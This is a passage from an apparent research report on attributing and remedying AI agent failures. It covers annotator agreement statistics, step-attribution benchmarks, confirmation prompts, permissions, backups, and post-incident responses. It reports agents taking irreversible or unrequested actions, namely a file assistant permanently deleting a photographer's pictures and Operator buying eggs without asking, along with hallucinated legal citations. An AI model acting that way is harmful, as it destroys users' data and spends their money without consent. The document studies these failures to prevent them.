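Investigators who keep a fuller record don't have to choose one format in advance. *Fine-MFA* (2026) records where the error occurred, its type, the evidence for it and how it spread to later steps. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows a primary cause and contributing causes. For the photographer's assistant, the record would contain the false statement at step 3, the release notes that contradict it, its effects at steps 9, 14 and 20, and the comparison that would have stopped the error from spreading. Investigators could later use these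 details, which a single label would omit, to identify the earliest error or the easiest fix.

### Measuring agreement

If two investigators would give the same incident different sources, the remedy depends on which of them got the case. Simple percentages exaggerate how well people agree, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

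Suppose two investigators, Ana and Ben, classify 50 incidents:

| | Ben: environment | Ben: intent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: environment | 30 | 5 |
| Ana: intent | 5 | 10 |

They agreed on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Each chose "environment" for 35 incidents, or 70%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale and works for any number of people.

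High agreement doesn't mean the labels are right or useful. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer independently classified 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1.00. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had hallucinated. Both people classified these by their consequence, legal liability, so the labels leave out the hallucination that caused the harm. The sample is also small enough that, even if the two would disagree on 14% of such incidents in the long run, they would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20.

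People who classify incidents from public reports tend to agree more about what happened than about why. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), agreement between the two coders averaged an alpha of 0.94 when they sorted incidents by area of use and ethical issue. It fell to 0.43 for recruitment, because one coder put dismissals decided by an AI under recruitment and the other put them under supervision. Jiao and colleagues had an alpha of 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. Their coders had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use, a distinction that depends on what the user intended.

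Agreement on causes can be much higher with detailed rules. Engineers in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) used a rulebook to sort 156 production incidents into four broad causes, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. When the researchers had 31 of them classified again, kappa was 0.89. *AgentRx* reports the same average kappa for three annotators who read the full logs of 30 failed runs and sorted them into nine categories. Several of those categories are close to the five sources. The researchers had developed the categories in the same three settings that the runs came from, so agreement might be lower elsewhere. No such figure exists for the five sources, which overlap more than the *AgentRx* categories do.

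### Finding the decisive step

Annotators find it much harder to agree on the exact step where a run went wrong than on which agent was responsible. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Pairs of annotators named the same responsible agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart. If each run has one correct answer and the annotators worked independently, a typical annotator found it at most about 63% of the time, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. These annotators were computer science students, and experts later settled the disagreements.

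Models do worse, although they have improved since 2025. In the original Who&When tests, which used GPT-4o, the best method identified the correct step 14.2% of the time. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how each step depends on earlier ones, did considerably better on the same collection.

| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best GPT-4o methods in Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
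| Who&When, teams assembled by software | *FALAT* | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Who&When, team designed by people | *FALAT* | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| 220 runs with full logs | Log-reading agent in Chen, Wang and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Best method in Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

A good score on short runs may not carry over to long ones. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran FALAT on LongRCA Bench with a different model, it found the right step only 2.8% of the time. Naming the right agent isn't much of an achievement, because always choosing the agent most often at fault in each type of task would give the right answer in 40.3% of the LongRCA runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a GPT-4o method that named the right agent in 59.8% of runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

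Better records help with diagnosis. When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the logs, the share of correct steps fell from 30% to 17%. Replaying parts of the run raised it to 33.3%. They also estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the logs provided, which contained only the agents' outputs.

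According to In and colleagues, the low scores are partly due to the tests themselves. Their experts differed on which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, so a test that accepts only one answer will mark some reasonable answers as wrong. Replays could settle some of these disputes, but not all failures have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent had given up while it could still have reached the goal. By convention, the label for such a run goes near the end, so always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. On the failures with a confirmed step, that rule did little better than chance.

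The photographer's loss belongs with those 66 failures, because nothing the assistant did after the deletion could bring the pictures back. A diagnostic tool trained to spot where agents give up may help little with such cases.

### Remedies that work whatever the source

Some remedies need no diagnosis because they target the harmful action rather than the belief behind it. Software that asks the photographer before any permanent deletion could save her pictures whether the assistant relied on an old fact, invented a comparison, misread "copies" or made a slip that involved no false belief.

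Confirmation works only if people read what they are approving. Users approved 93% of one coding agent's prompts, and some may have done so out of habit, though the rate doesn't show how often. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason from experience to start reading. Asking only before irreversible actions would keep the prompts rare. A company could also measure the problem by occasionally showing a test prompt that users should refuse, which triggers no real action, and counting the approvals.

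A confirmation question, like a restated plan, has to be concrete. Software should generate it from the disk's contents, because an assistant that writes the question itself may repeat its false belief and call "Wedding-2" a backup copy. Confirmation can also fail because the agent never asks, as when Operator bought the eggs.

A backup makes finding the source of the error less urgent, since the photographer can get her pictures back before anyone knows why they disappeared. But restoring data takes time, as it did for PocketOS, and may not recover everything. A backup also can't unsend an email or undo bromide poisoning. In the four-step chain, the assistant was wrong about the backups themselves, so somebody should test them by restoring a file rather than asking the assistant whether they exist.

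Limited permissions don't rely on anyone's attention, which is their main advantage over confirmation. But an agent asked to delete files needs permission to delete some of them, and ordinary permissions can't separate wanted files from unwanted ones in the same folder. A compromise is to let the agent move files into a holding folder but not empty it. The photographer would then have, say, 30 days to notice the loss, but she wouldn't get her disk space back until the end of that period, which is a drawback when the whole job was to free space.

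Human review is slower. The three experts who annotated Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run, so nobody can review every run of a busy agent this way. Reviewers may also trust the machine too much, or reach the right answer but fail to pass it on, as happened at Kenwood High School.

Companies can use software to choose which runs people review. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a language model asked to spot failures labeled 99% of the runs as failures and ranked them no better than guessing. A detector that compared the agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs scored 0.787, where guessing gives 0.5. Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when failures are rare. If 20 runs in 1,000 fail, and a detector catches half of them while flagging 10% of the good runs, reviewers would get 108 runs to read, of which 10 had failed.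 Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for review, not to replace review.

These remedies do much less for chatbots. A chatbot that gives wrong visa advice deletes nothing and needs no special permissions. The harm comes when someone acts on the answer, so the only general protection is for a person to check it first.

### A worked choice of remedy

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company supplies a file assistant to 100 photography studios. Each studio has lost pictures once, and each will lose pictures again in the same way if the company changes nothing. The logs contain little detail, so for every case the investigator records a probability of 0.6 for misjudged environment state, 0.3 for misread intent and 0.1 for outdated knowledge. These are rival explanations, so their probabilities add up to 1.

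Checking the state of the disk just before each deletion prevents 80% of the environment errors. Asking the user to clarify the request prevents 70% of the intent errors. Neither does anything about the other sources. Confirmation prevents 60% of all errors. If the probabilities are accurate, the company can expect these results:

| Remedy | Environment (60 cases) | Intent (30 cases) | Outdated knowledge (10 cases) | Losses prevented |
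|---|---|---|---|---|
| State checks for everyone | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Clarification for everyone | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Confirmation for everyone | 36 | 18 | 6 | 60 |
| Best remedy for each case | 48 | 21 | 6 | 75 |

If the company must use one remedy for all the studios, it should choose confirmation, even though state checks work better against the most likely source. If it could diagnose every case and give each studio the best remedy for its error, it would prevent 75 losses. Better records could therefore raise the share of losses prevented by up to 15 percentage points.

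The company gains the full 15 points only if every diagnosis is correct. Suppose the investigator identifies the right source in a share *a* of cases, and every wrong diagnosis leads to a remedy that prevents nothing. The company would then prevent 75*a* losses, which is more than 60 only if *a* is above 0.8. Choosing among three sources is easier than finding one step among 156, but 80% accuracy is still demanding. Below 80%, the company would do better to skip the diagnosis and ask everyone for confirmation.

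An investigator doesn't need exact probabilities to choose a remedy. State checks would be a better single remedy than confirmation only if the probability of an environment error rose above 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6. The choice is therefore the same whether that probability is 0.5 or 0.6.

How well confirmation works matters more. If users approved so many prompts by habit that confirmation prevented only 40% of errors, state checks would become the best single remedy, preventing 48 losses. Choosing the best remedy for each case would then prevent 73, so better records would help prevent another 25.

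The company may also be able to use two remedies at once. If state checks and confirmation fail independently, together they prevent 92% of environment errors and 60% of the rest, or about 79 losses, which is more than perfect diagnosis prevents with one remedy per studio. The failures may not be independent, though. A link that makes live files look like part of a test copy could make the check give a wrong result, which could then mislead the person who reads it. Each extra remedy also takes time or interrupts someone. Diagnosis is most valuable when these delays and interruptions make it impractical to give every user every remedy.

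Probabilities from one kind of work may also be wrong for another. In *AgentRx*, a misread or incomplete request was the critical failure in 49% of the failed retail customer-service runs but 9% of the Magentic-One runs. Invented information accounted for 3% of the retail failures and 18% of those in a set of runs from Who&When and a collection by Cemri and colleagues on how teams of agents fail. A company with no cases of its own should at least borrow figures from a similar job.

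### What organisations did after incidents

Researchers would have to follow up on past incidents to replace the invented prevention rates with real ones. Popchanovska and colleagues took a preliminary step by cataloguing what organisations, courts and regulators reportedly did after incidents. They used 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each. A language model extracted the reported actions and sorted 6,893 of the entries into 32 types of response, with up to five types per entry.

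| Reported response | Share of classified entries, by database |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or enforcement action | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restricting the system or its use | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure whether any of these responses reduced the harm, prevented another incident or sped up recovery. Their figures also don't establish that an organisation did what it had announced. A response may appear common only because it is easy to report. Journalists hear about lawsuits and fines more readily than about a change to an agent's permissions, so the remedies discussed above may be more widespread than the counts suggest.

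The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two people independently labelled 300 entries with a kappa of 0.76, but they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 27% of them. One entry concerns a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having killed two of his sons. The model labelled it as a case where someone had restricted the system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

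In some cases the response targeted people rather than the AI system. Popchanovska and colleagues traced five entries about fabricated legal citations. Courts imposed sanctions in all five, one lawyer promised to verify ChatGPT's output in future, and one firm dismissed the law clerk who had prepared a filing. None of the entries reports a restriction on the AI tool. Sanctions may well make lawyers more careful, but they don't reduce the chance that a model will invent a case for the next user.

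Popchanovska and colleagues propose linking responses to later outcomes, such as whether a similar incident happens again. The company with the file assistant could go further by randomly assigning half of its studios to confirmation and the other half to state checks. With only 50 studios in each group, chance could easily produce or hide a difference between 60% and 48%. The company would need about 270 studios in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the standard significance level.
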